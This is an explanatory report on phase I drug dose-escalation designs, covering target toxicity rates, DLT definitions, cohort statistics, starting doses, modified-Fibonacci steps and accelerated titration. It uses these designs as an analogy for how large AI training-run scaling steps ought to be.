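# Rule-based and model-based dose escalation, and what they imply for the size of AI scaling steps

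## What a dose-escalation trial decides and why AI scaling is compared with it

Dose escalation means raising the dose of a new drug in steps, from one small group of patients to the next, until side effects indicate that the dose is high enough. It is mostly done in phase I trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people. Before a trial opens, its investigators write down how large each step may be and which results should stop the escalation. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar decision when they choose how much larger the next training run should be than the last. Statisticians have studied dose escalation since at least the 1980s and know a good deal about how each design goes wrong. AI developers have had written policies on scaling only since 2023.

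### What a phase I trial is for

A phase I trial mainly produces a dose. Phase II patients generally receive that dose while doctors look for early signs that the drug works, and a phase III trial then compares the drug with the standard treatment. In most branches of medicine, healthy volunteers take the first doses, but cancer trials enrol patients, partly because so many cancer drugs are toxic. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical phase I cancer trial as having some tens of patients, no comparison group, and many participants whose disease has stopped responding to standard treatment.

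Investigators base the starting dose on animal studies and set it very low, because animals can be a poor guide to what people will tolerate. Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, report that many investigators prefer not to fix the later doses until they have seen some human results. The investigators treat a few patients, watch them for a set period (often the first cycle of treatment), and then raise the dose, repeat it, lower it or end the trial. The design recommends one of these four actions, but *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* stresses that the final decision rests on clinical judgement.

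A dose-escalation trial can go too high or stop too low, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. It goes too high if it gives patients, or recommends for later trials, a dose that harms more people than the investigators had agreed to accept. According to *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, most responses to cancer drugs occur at 80 to 120 percent of the highest tolerable dose, so recommending too low a dose may cause a useful drug to fail in phase II or III. Escalating too slowly is also a problem, even if the trial ends at the right dose, because each extra group at the lowest doses consists of seriously ill people taking a dose that probably does nothing for them. For this reason, *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* treats rapid escalation as a principle of the field alongside safety.

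No design removes the first risk entirely. Hather and Mackey point out that phase I trials often have to give some patients unsafe doses to find the limit. If a trial never reached a harmful dose, researchers would know only that the limit is higher than the doses they tested.

### The basic terms

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. Investigators define which side effects qualify before the trial starts, and cancer trials usually base the definition on a standard severity scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, puts the usual cut-off at grade 3. It can be hard to tell whether the drug caused an event, because a very sick patient may also get worse from the cancer or another medicine. Hather and Mackey explain that an event counts as a DLT whenever nobody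 can rule the drug out. They add that doctors sometimes recognise an outcome as a DLT only after several patients have had it, by which time the trial may have moved to a higher dose based on a count that was too low.

A cohort is a group of patients, often three, who receive the same dose before the next dosing decision. Several cohorts in a row may receive the same dose.

The dose-toxicity curve gives the probability of a DLT at each dose. Designers nearly always assume the curve rises, because more of a toxic drug does more harm, but nobody knows its height or steepness when the trial begins. The target toxicity rate is the DLT probability the designers will accept at the dose they recommend. In cancer trials it is often between 20 and 33 percent, depending on how the designers weigh the drug's harm against the disease.

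With a curve and a target, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose DLT probability is closest to, or just under, the target. *AplusB*, a paper on software for rule-based designs, contrasts this statistical definition with that of the US National Cancer Institute, which defines the MTD as the highest dose without "unacceptable side effects" and gives no number. Hather and Mackey found a similar gap in the 3+3 rule, the most common design, where the MTD is whatever dose the rule arrives at. The distinction matters for scoring a design. A statistician can work out how often a trial misses the MTD if the MTD is a fact about the drug and the patients, but not if it is defined as the procedure's output, because then the procedure can't be wrong.

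### Three families of design

A rule-based design applies fixed rules to the latest toxicity counts and fits no curve. For example, the dose goes up if none of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Doctors can apply such rules at the bedside without a statistician, and Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suspected that ease of explanation might be the only reason the vast majority of phase I trials still used them. Twelve years later, *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* still called them the mainstream. However, these rules waste information. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* observes that the 3+3 rule uses only data from patients at the current dose, so results at lower doses don't affect the choice.

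Statisticians developed the first model-based designs in the 1990s. These designs fit a dose-toxicity curve to all the data and use it to pick the next dose. A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at 33 mg therefore raises the estimated risk at other doses too, such as 20 mg and 50 mg, even if nobody has taken them yet. Model-based designs yield more information from each patient, but the extra information comes partly from the assumed shape of the curve, which may be wrong.

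A model-assisted design falls between rule-based and model-based designs. Before the trial, the statistician uses a simple statistical model at each dose separately to compute a decision table tuned to a chosen target. During the trial, the team looks up its next move in the table, as it would with a rule-based design.

The borders between the families are not firm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues group several table designs with the model-based ones, and Jaki and colleagues define their third class as Bayesian methods that do not use a curve. The important practical differences are whether a result at one dose changes the estimate at another, and whether the team needs to run a calculation while patients are waiting.

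### The same decision in AI

Dose escalation and AI scaling both require someone to choose the next increment before knowing what harm it will do. An oncologist who has seen the effects of 33 mg must decide whether to give three more people 50 mg. An AI developer who has tested the present model must decide how much further to push the next one. Moving up is the most direct way to find out what the next level is like, but it may also cause the harm. Small steps limit the damage from any one surprise but take longer, which means patients on useless doses in a trial and delayed benefits or a lost lead in AI development.

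Economists have begun to model this problem without reference to drugs. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where the effects emerge over time at a fixed scale. Waiting postpones the gains, but scaling up risks an irreversible commitment to a dangerous technology.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger in AI development. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long the increase takes. In Gan's model, dividing one large advance into four small ones does not change the total step hazard unless safety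 research in the meantime makes the later steps less dangerous. Similarly, going from 10 mg to 50 mg in three steps protects patients only because the investigators look at the results after each step and may stop.

AI developers have already faced this problem. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until smaller training runs and tests provided more evidence about the model's behaviour. A few weeks earlier, employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

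AI policy proposals have long borrowed from medicine, usually the idea of licensing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined proposals for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration and found that the approach fits AI badly in several ways. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for and can estimate how likely they are, whereas the list of possible AI harms is uncertain. That objection also applies to the comparison with dose escalation, since every design above begins with a defined DLT. But the question of step size is narrower than the question of licensing, and it arises whether or not a regulator is involved.

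### Measuring an AI step

A trial measures its steps in milligrams. The nearest AI counterpart is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Raw compute is a misleading unit, however, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so a new model may outperform an old one trained with the same compute. Effective compute corrects for this by counting more efficient algorithms as additional compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a safety policy that the AI developer has since replaced, defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance gain that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Its successor, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives an example in which three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective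 scaleup".

The efficiency figure in this multiplication is hard to determine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses efficiency as a function f(C). If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C), so when f(C) is 3 it needs a third as much. But f may change with C, so a method that triples efficiency in small experiments might do better or worse than that in the largest run, which is the one that matters for safety. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the same warning and adds that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. A single efficiency figure doesn't separate these two effects. *GATE* still concludes that effective compute is useful enough to work with. Anthropic's 2025 policy called the measurement an open research question.

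A scaling step is the increase from one AI training run to the next. It can be measured in effective compute, capability, or prediction loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of unseen text. One measure of capability is a score on an index that combines many tests, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests as a basis for limits. A developer chooses the amount of compute before training, much as a doctor chooses a dose in milligrams, but can measure capability only once the model exists.

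### One drug and nine patients

This report compares the clinical designs using the same invented drug, which has six doses. The increases between doses shrink from 100 percent at the bottom to 33 percent at the top. The target toxicity rate is 0.30.

| Dose level | Amount (mg) | True DLT probability | Patients so far | DLTs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
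| 3 | 33 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 70 | 0.45 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 93 | 0.60 | 0 | – |

Dose 4 is therefore the MTD, and giving dose 5 or 6 would overshoot it. The investigators cannot see the column of true probabilities. They have results from nine patients, three at each of the lowest three doses, with one DLT. For this drug, this exact pattern occurs 24 percent of the time, and the only more common pattern is no DLTs, at 32 percent.

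Nine patients provide very little information about the true DLT rates. The chance of exactly one DLT among three patients is 0.38 at a true rate of 0.20 (3 × 0.20 × 0.80²), 0.44 at 0.30, and 0.41 at 0.45. The result at dose 3 is therefore slightly more likely at a dose at the limit, or well above it, than at dose 3's actual rate of 0.20. Even a rate of 0.10 would produce it about one time in four. The lower-dose cohorts with no DLTs are only weak evidence of safety, since three patients at a dose with a true rate of 0.30 would all avoid a DLT about a third of the time.

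The investigators must now choose a dose for the next three patients. On the true curve, the chance of two or more DLTs among them is 22 percent at 50 mg, 10 percent if the trial stays at 33 mg, and 3 percent if it goes back to 20 mg. The investigators don't know these figures, or that 50 mg is the dose they are looking for. As far as they can tell, it might be as dangerous as 93 mg really is. The established designs lead to different next steps when applied to the results from the same nine patients.

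## Choosing an acceptable rate of harm

The invented drug has a target toxicity rate of 0.30. In a real trial, the investigators must choose that number before they treat anyone, and there is no formula for it. According to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, the choice depends on the disease, the treatment, the available alternatives, the patients' fitness, and which side effects will count as dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). Some trials have set targets above the usual range, as high as 0.40.

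### Targets that trials have used

A stroke trial of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, had one of the lower targets. *The neuroprotection with statin therapy for acute recovery trial* sought the highest dose with less than a 10 percent risk of muscle or liver damage, using a design tuned to settle on a dose with a risk of 7 to 13 percent. A much higher rate would have been hard to defend, because many stroke patients live for years and the evidence that the drug might protect their brains came from rodents.

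The investigators in Matchpoint, a leukaemia trial, were willing to accept DLTs in up to 40 percent of patients. The patients had chronic myeloid leukaemia in blast phase, the stage at which this slow disease turns acute. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* (Brock, Billingham and colleagues, 2017) puts their median survival at 6.5 to 11 months. Conventional chemotherapy can produce complete responses in 20 to 40 percent of such patients. The investigators accepted this rate of DLTs in the hope that adding a newer drug, ponatinib, would take the response rate above 45 percent. The two response rates are not quite comparable, because Matchpoint's also includes much weaker responses.

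Some of the harm in a trial would happen without the new drug. *Dose escalation of tolinapant (ASTX660) in combination with standard radical chemoradiotherapy*, a protocol for cervical cancer, sets a target DLT rate of 25 percent because the existing treatment is thought to cause DLTs in 5 to 15 percent of patients. Tolinapant can therefore add 10 to 20 percentage points. If patients took a drug on its own, the same target would allow that drug to cause DLTs in 25 percent of them.

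Other investigators rely on precedent. *Re-evaluating previous dose and allowing increasing recovery (REPAIR)* (Murrell, Andratschke and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a trial of repeat radiotherapy to the chest. It accepts severe, life-threatening or fatal complications in up to 35 percent of patients within a year, and notes that trials using the 3+3 rule allow a similar level. Precedent is a weak reason, and the similarity is doubtful, since Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put the 3+3 rule's target rate between 17 and 26 percent. Murrell and colleagues argue more convincingly elsewhere in the protocol that doctors who keep to the usual lifetime radiation limits often have to undertreat the tumour or withhold radiotherapy altogether.

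A single percentage also gives a death the same weight as any other DLT. REPAIR therefore has a second rule, which closes a dose level if the treatment kills three of its first ten patients. *Magnetic resonance guided adaptive stereotactic body radiotherapy for lung tumors* (Regnery, Ristau and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier trial in which high-dose radiotherapy close to the main airways killed 15 percent of patients. At that death rate, the rule would close a dose level only 18 percent of the time, although each death would also count as a DLT and push REPAIR's model towards lower doses.

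Healthy volunteers have no disease for the drug to treat, and regulators hold their trials to a different standard. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* calls a search for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) inappropriate for them. Under the guideline, dosing should stop, at least for a review, after one serious adverse reaction, or after severe reactions in two volunteers in the same cohort. ("Serious" refers to consequences such as a hospital stay, "severe" to intensity.) If the one DLT at 33 mg of the invented drug had been a serious reaction in a healthy volunteer, dosing should have stopped at least for a review, before any consideration of 50 mg.

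### What counts as a DLT

A target of 25 percent may permit more harm than a target of 33 percent if its definition of a DLT excludes more harmful events. The leukaemia trial in *Safety and efficacy of BAY1436032 in IDH1-mutant AML* had a limit of 25 percent, but its definition left out some dangerous events. For example, it excluded tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release large amounts of their contents into the blood, if doctors managed it successfully and it resolved within seven days without organ damage. Matchpoint's definition is also narrow in places. It counts a severe side effect outside the blood only if the best medical care cannot manage it and it is likely to endanger life or do lasting damage, so a 40 percent rate of such harm is high.

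Reclassifying one event can change the dose. *How to design a dose-finding study* describes a trial of rViscumin, a protein tested against solid tumours, with a target risk of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) of 20 percent. The first ten patients took ten rising doses without trouble. The eleventh, at 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, had severe fatigue, which counted as a DLT. After patient 26 had a DLT at 4,800, the safety committee reviewed patient 11's fatigue and decided that it was not a DLT because it had resolved the same day. With that event removed, the estimated risk at 5,600 was 21 percent, so patient 27 received a higher dose even though patient 26 had just had a DLT. The trial recommended 5,600, with an estimated risk of 16 percent and a 95 percent interval from 6 to 44 percent.

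The protocol exempted only nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could control quickly. The committee added an exception for fatigue after seeing the data. It may well have been right about the fatigue, but investigators fix the definition in advance to avoid making exceptions after they see the results.

The definition also includes the length of observation. Most cancer trials count only the first one or two monthly cycles, a habit from chemotherapy. According to *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints*, this suits newer drugs badly because patients take them for much longer. Suppose 33 mg of the invented drug causes a DLT in 20 percent of patients during the first cycle, and in 15 percent of the remaining patients later in the year. The one-year rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32 percent. That puts 33 mg over the target, although it is one level below the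 MTD when only the first cycle is counted.

Longer observation slows a trial unless the design can use data from patients whose follow-up is incomplete. The lung cancer trial in *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* began with the 3+3 rule, but its investigators switched to a model-based design that gives such patients partial weight, because they wanted to account for late side effects. *CONCORDE*, another lung cancer trial, monitors patients for DLTs for up to 13.5 months after radiotherapy starts, though its investigators expect 90 percent of them in the first 4.5 months.

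Even with a well-chosen window, a DLT is still a yes-or-no event, which is a problem. *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR + /HER2−advanced breast cancer* reports one DLT among four patients at the highest dose. That rate of 25 percent was just under the trial's 26 percent threshold for raising the dose, yet all four patients had to interrupt treatment because of side effects within the first two cycles. *Health-related quality of life as an endpoint in oncology phase I trials* points out that a moderate side effect lasting for months may also wear a patient down without counting as a DLT. Project Optimus, a US Food and Drug Administration programme on cancer dosing, encourages investigators to include milder symptoms, but *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* found that over 80 percent of the articles it reviewed still modelled toxicity as yes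 or no.

### Matching the design to the target

Some designs have a target built into their rules, whether or not the investigators have chosen it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated several of these with true DLT rates of 9 percent at the second dose, 20 percent at the third and 34 percent at the fourth. With a target of 10 percent, the second dose is the MTD. The 3+3 rule picked it in 27 percent of simulated trials. A rule with groups of five patients, built for a target of 20 to 25 percent, picked it in 29 percent, and another built for 10 to 15 percent picked it in about 43 percent. Both of these rules use groups of five, so the improvement comes mainly from the thresholds and not from larger groups.

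The same thing happened with a higher target of 33 percent, which makes the fourth dose the MTD. Rules built for about 20 percent found it in only 20 to 31 percent of trials, while two rules with higher targets found it in roughly 40 percent. Even those two missed it in most trials, partly because neighbouring doses on this curve are hard to tell apart. For the invented drug, whose target is 30 percent, a rule built for 20 percent would tend to choose 33 mg, which is one level too low.

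Model-based and model-assisted designs let investigators enter the target directly. This removes the mismatch, but finding the dose that meets the target is still difficult. On the same curve, four of the five such designs that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues tested became less accurate as the target rose from 10 to 33 percent.

### How little a small cohort proves

Three patients without a DLT are only weak evidence that a dose is safe, and a confidence limit shows how weak. Suppose the true DLT probability at a dose is p and the patients' outcomes are independent. The chance that none of n patients has a DLT is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

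(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three patients, 0.05^(1/3) is about 0.37, which gives a limit of 63 percent. If the true DLT rate were higher, all three patients would avoid a DLT less than one time in twenty. Six patients without a DLT lower the limit to 39 percent, which is still above the target DLT rate of nearly every cancer trial.

For larger groups, the upper limit is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. Ruling out a rate of p therefore takes about 3/p patients without an event.

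| Patients, none with a DLT | Exact upper limit | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

The investigators would need nine DLT-free patients at a single dose (ten by the shortcut) to rule out a rate of 0.30 or more there. The invented trial has only nine patients, spread over three doses. If risk rises with dose, the three DLT-free patients at 20 mg also count as evidence about 10 mg, and the limit at 10 mg falls to 39 percent. Safety at 10 mg does not prove safety at 20 mg, so the limit at 20 mg stays at 63 percent. At 33 mg, with one DLT in three patients, the limit is 86 percent.

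These limits are the highest rates of harm that the counts alone cannot exclude. They are not estimates, and few oncologists would expect 20 mg to harm 63 percent of patients. Any tighter conclusion has to rest on something besides the counts, such as animal studies, experience with similar drugs or an assumed curve.

Published intervals often look even wider because they are two-sided, leaving 2.5 percent at each end. When none of three patients had a DLT, the dalpiciclib report gives a range from 0 to 71 percent. PROQURE-I, a prostate cancer trial with a target of 30 percent, uses a two-sided interval to decide when to stop. If no patient at any dose has had a DLT, the protocol in *Tolerability of concurrent external beam radiotherapy* accepts the highest dose once the upper limit is below 50 percent. Six patients are enough, because they bring the limit down to 46 percent. At a dose with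 a true DLT rate of 40 percent, all six patients would avoid a DLT only about 5 percent of the time, so the rule is less lax for a 30 percent target than the 50 percent limit suggests.

Rare, serious harms are much harder to rule out. Ruling out a death rate of 2 percent takes about 150 patients without a death, but most phase I cancer trials enrol a few dozen. A rate of 2 percent is realistic, because *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 trials in children and found fatal drug-related events in 2.09 percent of patients.

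### Harming some patients for the sake of others

When a trial with a target of 33 percent goes to plan, about a third of the patients at the recommended dose have a DLT. *How to design a dose-finding study* also describes a trial of homoharringtonine for leukaemia, in which four of the twelve patients who took the dose that the investigators later recommended had DLTs. One can object that those four suffered mainly so that later patients would get the right dose, and that a fixed target makes such harm part of the plan.

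The usual reply is that the risk is in the patients' own interest. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* argues that cell-killing cancer drugs do not work without some toxicity, and therefore recommends minimising the number of undertreated patients as well as overtreated ones. For the same reason, the Matchpoint trial started at the third of its four doses, because its patients had little time to try weak ones.

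The strength of this reply depends on the disease. In the pooled children's trials, 28 percent of patients with blood cancers responded to treatment, but only 3 percent of those with solid tumours did. That 3 percent is not far above the overall rate of fatal drug reactions, and patients who respond do not always live longer. The reply is also weaker for newer targeted drugs, because a higher dose may cause more side effects without adding any benefit.

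Another reply is that patients can still be harmed when no target is stated. Investigators who use the 3+3 rule never state an acceptable rate, and *How to design a dose-finding study* warns that the dose they choose often carries a risk far from what clinicians would accept. An ethics committee can reject a target of 40 percent only if someone has written it down. This is a good argument for stating a number, but it doesn't show that any particular number is fair.

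Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from the drug they test. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* describes the purpose of their phase I trials as inducing harm to learn whether a drug is safe and tolerable. Only the benefit to other people, together with keeping the harm small, can justify this. Analyses of past trials suggest that most of the harm has been mild and brief. The lack of medical benefit to volunteers is a good reason to stop after one serious reaction.

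## Choosing the starting dose and the size of each step

After investigators choose a target rate and define a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), they need a list of doses. They take the lowest from animal data, then decide how far apart to space the rest. These choices affect how many patients receive doses too weak to help them and how far the trial may overshoot the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

### The first dose

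The starting dose for traditional cancer drugs is usually based on the LD10, the dose that kills 10 percent of animals. According to Rubinstein and Simon's *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, the first patients receive a tenth of the mouse LD10, or a third of the beagle LD10 if that is lower. Investigators convert doses between species using milligrams per square metre of body surface area. On that scale, the mouse LD10 roughly equals the human MTD, so the starting dose should be about a tenth of the MTD. Investigators check a second species because mouse data alone were not a safe guide for about 20 percent of some 90 drugs.

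Body weight is a worse basis for converting doses than surface area. In *Mouse to Man*, Schneiderman mentions an elephant that received a drug at the human dose per kilogram, with disastrous results. Schneiderman also admitted in 1967 that the fractions used to set starting doses came from personal experience. People who worked with these drugs had found that a tenth of the tolerated animal dose by weight, or a third by surface area, seldom caused trouble. The right fraction depends on how steep the dose-toxicity curve is, and Schneiderman wanted investigators to state the slope they were assuming.

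In *Animal toxicology for early clinical trials with anticancer agents*, Rozencweig, von Hoff and colleagues later compared animal and human data for 21 drugs. They found that a sixth of the mouse LD10, or a third of the lowest toxic dose in dogs, corresponded to an acceptable human dose. A tenth of the mouse LD10 is therefore a little cautious on average. But mice and dogs differed greatly in how well they tolerated individual drugs, so the average gives little assurance of safety to the first person taking a new one.

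The doses that are toxic to animals are an even poorer guide when a drug acts on a human target that animals lack or have in a different form. The alternative is the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. *Setting the first in human dose*, a guide from the European patient-education body EUPATI, explains that investigators use the MABEL for many biotechnology medicines. They estimate it from all the relevant laboratory and animal data, then apply a safety factor that depends on things such as the drug's novelty and potency. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, investigators work out both the MABEL and the dose at which animals showed no harm, according to slides from EFSPI, a federation of pharmaceutical statisticians.

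The best-known failure of a starting dose is the March 2006 London trial of the antibody TGN1412 in healthy volunteers. Bailey (2008), in *Design of dose-escalation trials*, lists the planned doses as 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg per kilogram, with six volunteers on the drug and two on placebo at each. Volunteers were in intensive care within hours of the first dose (Royal Statistical Society, 2007), so the trial never reached the planned fivefold, fourfold and 2.5-fold increases. An expert group concluded later that year that the MABEL approach would have made the first dose at least 20 times lower, according to *Effective Implementation of the revised EMA First-into-Human (FiH) Guidance*. That would have been 0.005 mg per kilogram or less.

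### What a low start costs

A lower starting dose is safer but adds steps. If the MTD is R times the starting dose and each step multiplies the dose by r, the trial needs ln R / ln r steps, rounded up, to reach the MTD. For example, if the MTD is 100 times the starting dose and each step doubles the dose, ln 100 / ln 2 is 6.6, so the trial needs seven steps.

Many cancer trials use smaller steps, known as the modified Fibonacci scheme. The dose rises by 100 percent, then 67, 50 and 40 percent, and by about 33 percent each time after that. The invented drug's doses of 10, 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg follow this scheme. The first four increases multiply the dose by 2 × 1.67 × 1.5 × 1.4, or 7.0. The remaining factor of 14.3 takes ten more steps of 33 percent, since ln 14.3 / ln 1.33 is 9.3. The total is 14 steps, twice as many as with doubling.

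If each cohort has three patients and four weeks of observation, the trial treats at least 42 patients over 56 weeks before anyone receives a dose that high. With doubling, the figures are 21 patients and 28 weeks.

The scheme works reasonably well when the animal data are right. Rubinstein and Simon calculate that a trial would need only five or six increases if the mouse LD10 accurately predicted the human MTD, but they add that it often doesn't. If the starting dose is 100 times too low instead of ten times, the trial needs about eight more steps, all of them small. The scheme takes its large steps first and slows down at seven times the starting dose, whether the MTD is 8 or 800 times the starting dose.

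### Where the Fibonacci steps came from

In a Fibonacci series, each number is the sum of the two before it, as in 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Schneiderman brought the series into dose finding as an alternative to a plan that many physicians thought too risky because its jumps grew larger as the dose rose. The idea came from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who had proposed it for a different purpose. Investigators would choose a lowest dose, a highest possible dose and a number of steps, then space the doses using the gaps in a Fibonacci series in reverse order.

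For example, the series above has gaps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Reversed and scaled to run from 10 to 130 mg, they become increases of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 10 mg, which gives doses of 10, 60, 90, 110, 120 and 130 mg. Schneiderman liked the caution of the shrinking steps but pointed out that if patients tolerated the highest dose, the investigators would have to start a new search, and its first jump would almost always be larger than the one they had just made.

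The modified scheme in use today has little in common with Bellman's, in which the steps shrink in milligrams. Only the percentage increases shrink in the modified scheme, and the invented drug's steps grow from 10 mg at the lowest dose to 23 mg at the highest. The modified scheme isn't a Fibonacci series either, because successive Fibonacci numbers soon settle into increases of about 62 percent.

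In *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, Penel and Kramar (2012) checked the doses in 81 published trials that reported using the scheme. The table gives each dose as a multiple of the starting dose.

| Dose level | Fibonacci series | Modified Fibonacci | Median in the trials | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 | 4 |
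| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 6 | 13 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 32 |
| 8 | 34 | 17 | 16 | 128 |
| 10 | 89 | 29 | 23 | 512 |
| 12 | 233 | 52 | 38 | 2,048 |

The typical trial raised doses more slowly than the scheme does, although only three trials reached level 12. The trials varied widely, and 13 of them had at least one increase well above the planned size. Penel and Kramar concluded that researchers should drop the term and list their doses instead. Other trials support their conclusion. *A phase I clinical trial of dose escalation of lobaplatin* uses the term for adding 5 mg per square metre at every level, starting from 30. *Phase I study to evaluate the maximum tolerated dose of the combination*, a protocol for a herbal extract given with chemotherapy, uses it for one increase of 50 percent and one of 33 percent.

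Rubinstein and Simon see no real justification for the standard percentages. Like rule-based designs, the scheme probably owes much of its popularity to being easy to explain. Taking smaller steps as the danger grows makes sense, but the scheme shrinks them on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is evidence that the danger has grown.

### Accelerated titration

In *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (1997), Simon, Freidlin and colleagues proposed using side effects to decide when to slow down. Their fastest designs start with one patient at each dose and roughly double the dose each time by taking two 40 percent steps at once (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). This accelerated phase ends when one patient has a DLT or two have moderate (grade 2) side effects. The investigators wait for a second moderate case because it is often hard to tell whether the drug or the illness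 caused the first. When the phase ends, they add two patients at the current dose and continue with ordinary cohorts of three to six and single steps of 40 percent.

The designs also allow a patient's dose to change between courses of treatment. A patient who has had no more than mild side effects gets a higher dose in the next course. After moderate side effects the dose stays the same, and after a DLT it goes down. In a conventional trial, the first patients stay on their low dose even if they tolerate it well.

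To test these ideas, Simon and colleagues fitted a model to data from 20 real trials of nine drugs. The model gives patient i in course j a toxicity score:

y = log(d + αD) + β + ε

Here d is the current dose and D is the sum of the patient's earlier doses. The constant α measures how much toxicity accumulates, β is the patient's sensitivity, and ε is random variation from one course to the next. Three cut-offs divide the score into mild, moderate, dose-limiting and life-threatening toxicity. Only three of the 20 trials showed substantial accumulation, which was reassuring for raising doses within patients.

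The team then simulated 1,000 trials from each of the 20 fitted models. These are the average results per trial, counting each patient's worst side effect over three courses:

| Design | Patients | No more than mild toxicity | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cohorts of 3–6, 40% steps | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 2: single patients, 40% steps | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 3: single patients, doubling | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
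| 4: as 3, but side effects in any course end the fast phase | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

All four designs were about equally accurate at finding the MTD. Design 4 needed about half as many patients as the conventional design and gave about 18 fewer people a dose with little effect, but it caused about two more cases of severe toxicity. For an individual patient the change looks less favourable, because the chance of a grade 3 or 4 side effect rose from 18 percent to about 45 percent. Many of these patients would accept the higher risk for a better chance of an effective dose, but they should know about it.

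The saving in time came from doubling the dose. When patients are plentiful, recruiting three takes little longer than recruiting one, so the trial's length depends on the number of cohorts. Design 2 needed slightly more cohorts than the conventional design, while designs 3 and 4 needed substantially fewer. Raising doses within patients hardly affected the number of patients or cohorts, but in design 4 it reduced the number of patients with no more than mild toxicity from 7.0 to 4.8 and increased the number of grade 4 cases from 2.8 to 3.2.

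Results from real trials support some of this. *Accelerated titration designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) reviewed 36 trials with 911 patients and a median enrollment of 22. The accelerated phase exceeded the final recommended dose in only four trials. Thirteen patients (1.4 percent) died of known or suspected drug toxicity, one of them during the accelerated phase. The rate was 0.5 percent in a broader review of phase I trials that the paper cites. The drugs differed, so the designs may not explain the higher rate, but Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that a fast start may have taken some trials further past the right dose later on.

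Investigators had also chosen these drugs carefully, mostly from familiar classes or from biological agents with little risk of lasting organ damage. Many made the design more cautious, for instance by limiting later dose increases to between 15 and 30 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration has recommended larger later increases, of 50 percent, according to *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*.

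Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012) found in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* that 42 percent of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs used accelerated titration. In these trials, the MTD was on average at least twice as far above the starting dose as in trials using the 3+3 rule, yet similar numbers of patients received doses below the MTD. Accelerated titration apparently let investigators cover a wider range of doses while undertreating about as many patients, although they may also have chosen it when they knew their starting dose was very low.

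### Escalation guided by blood levels

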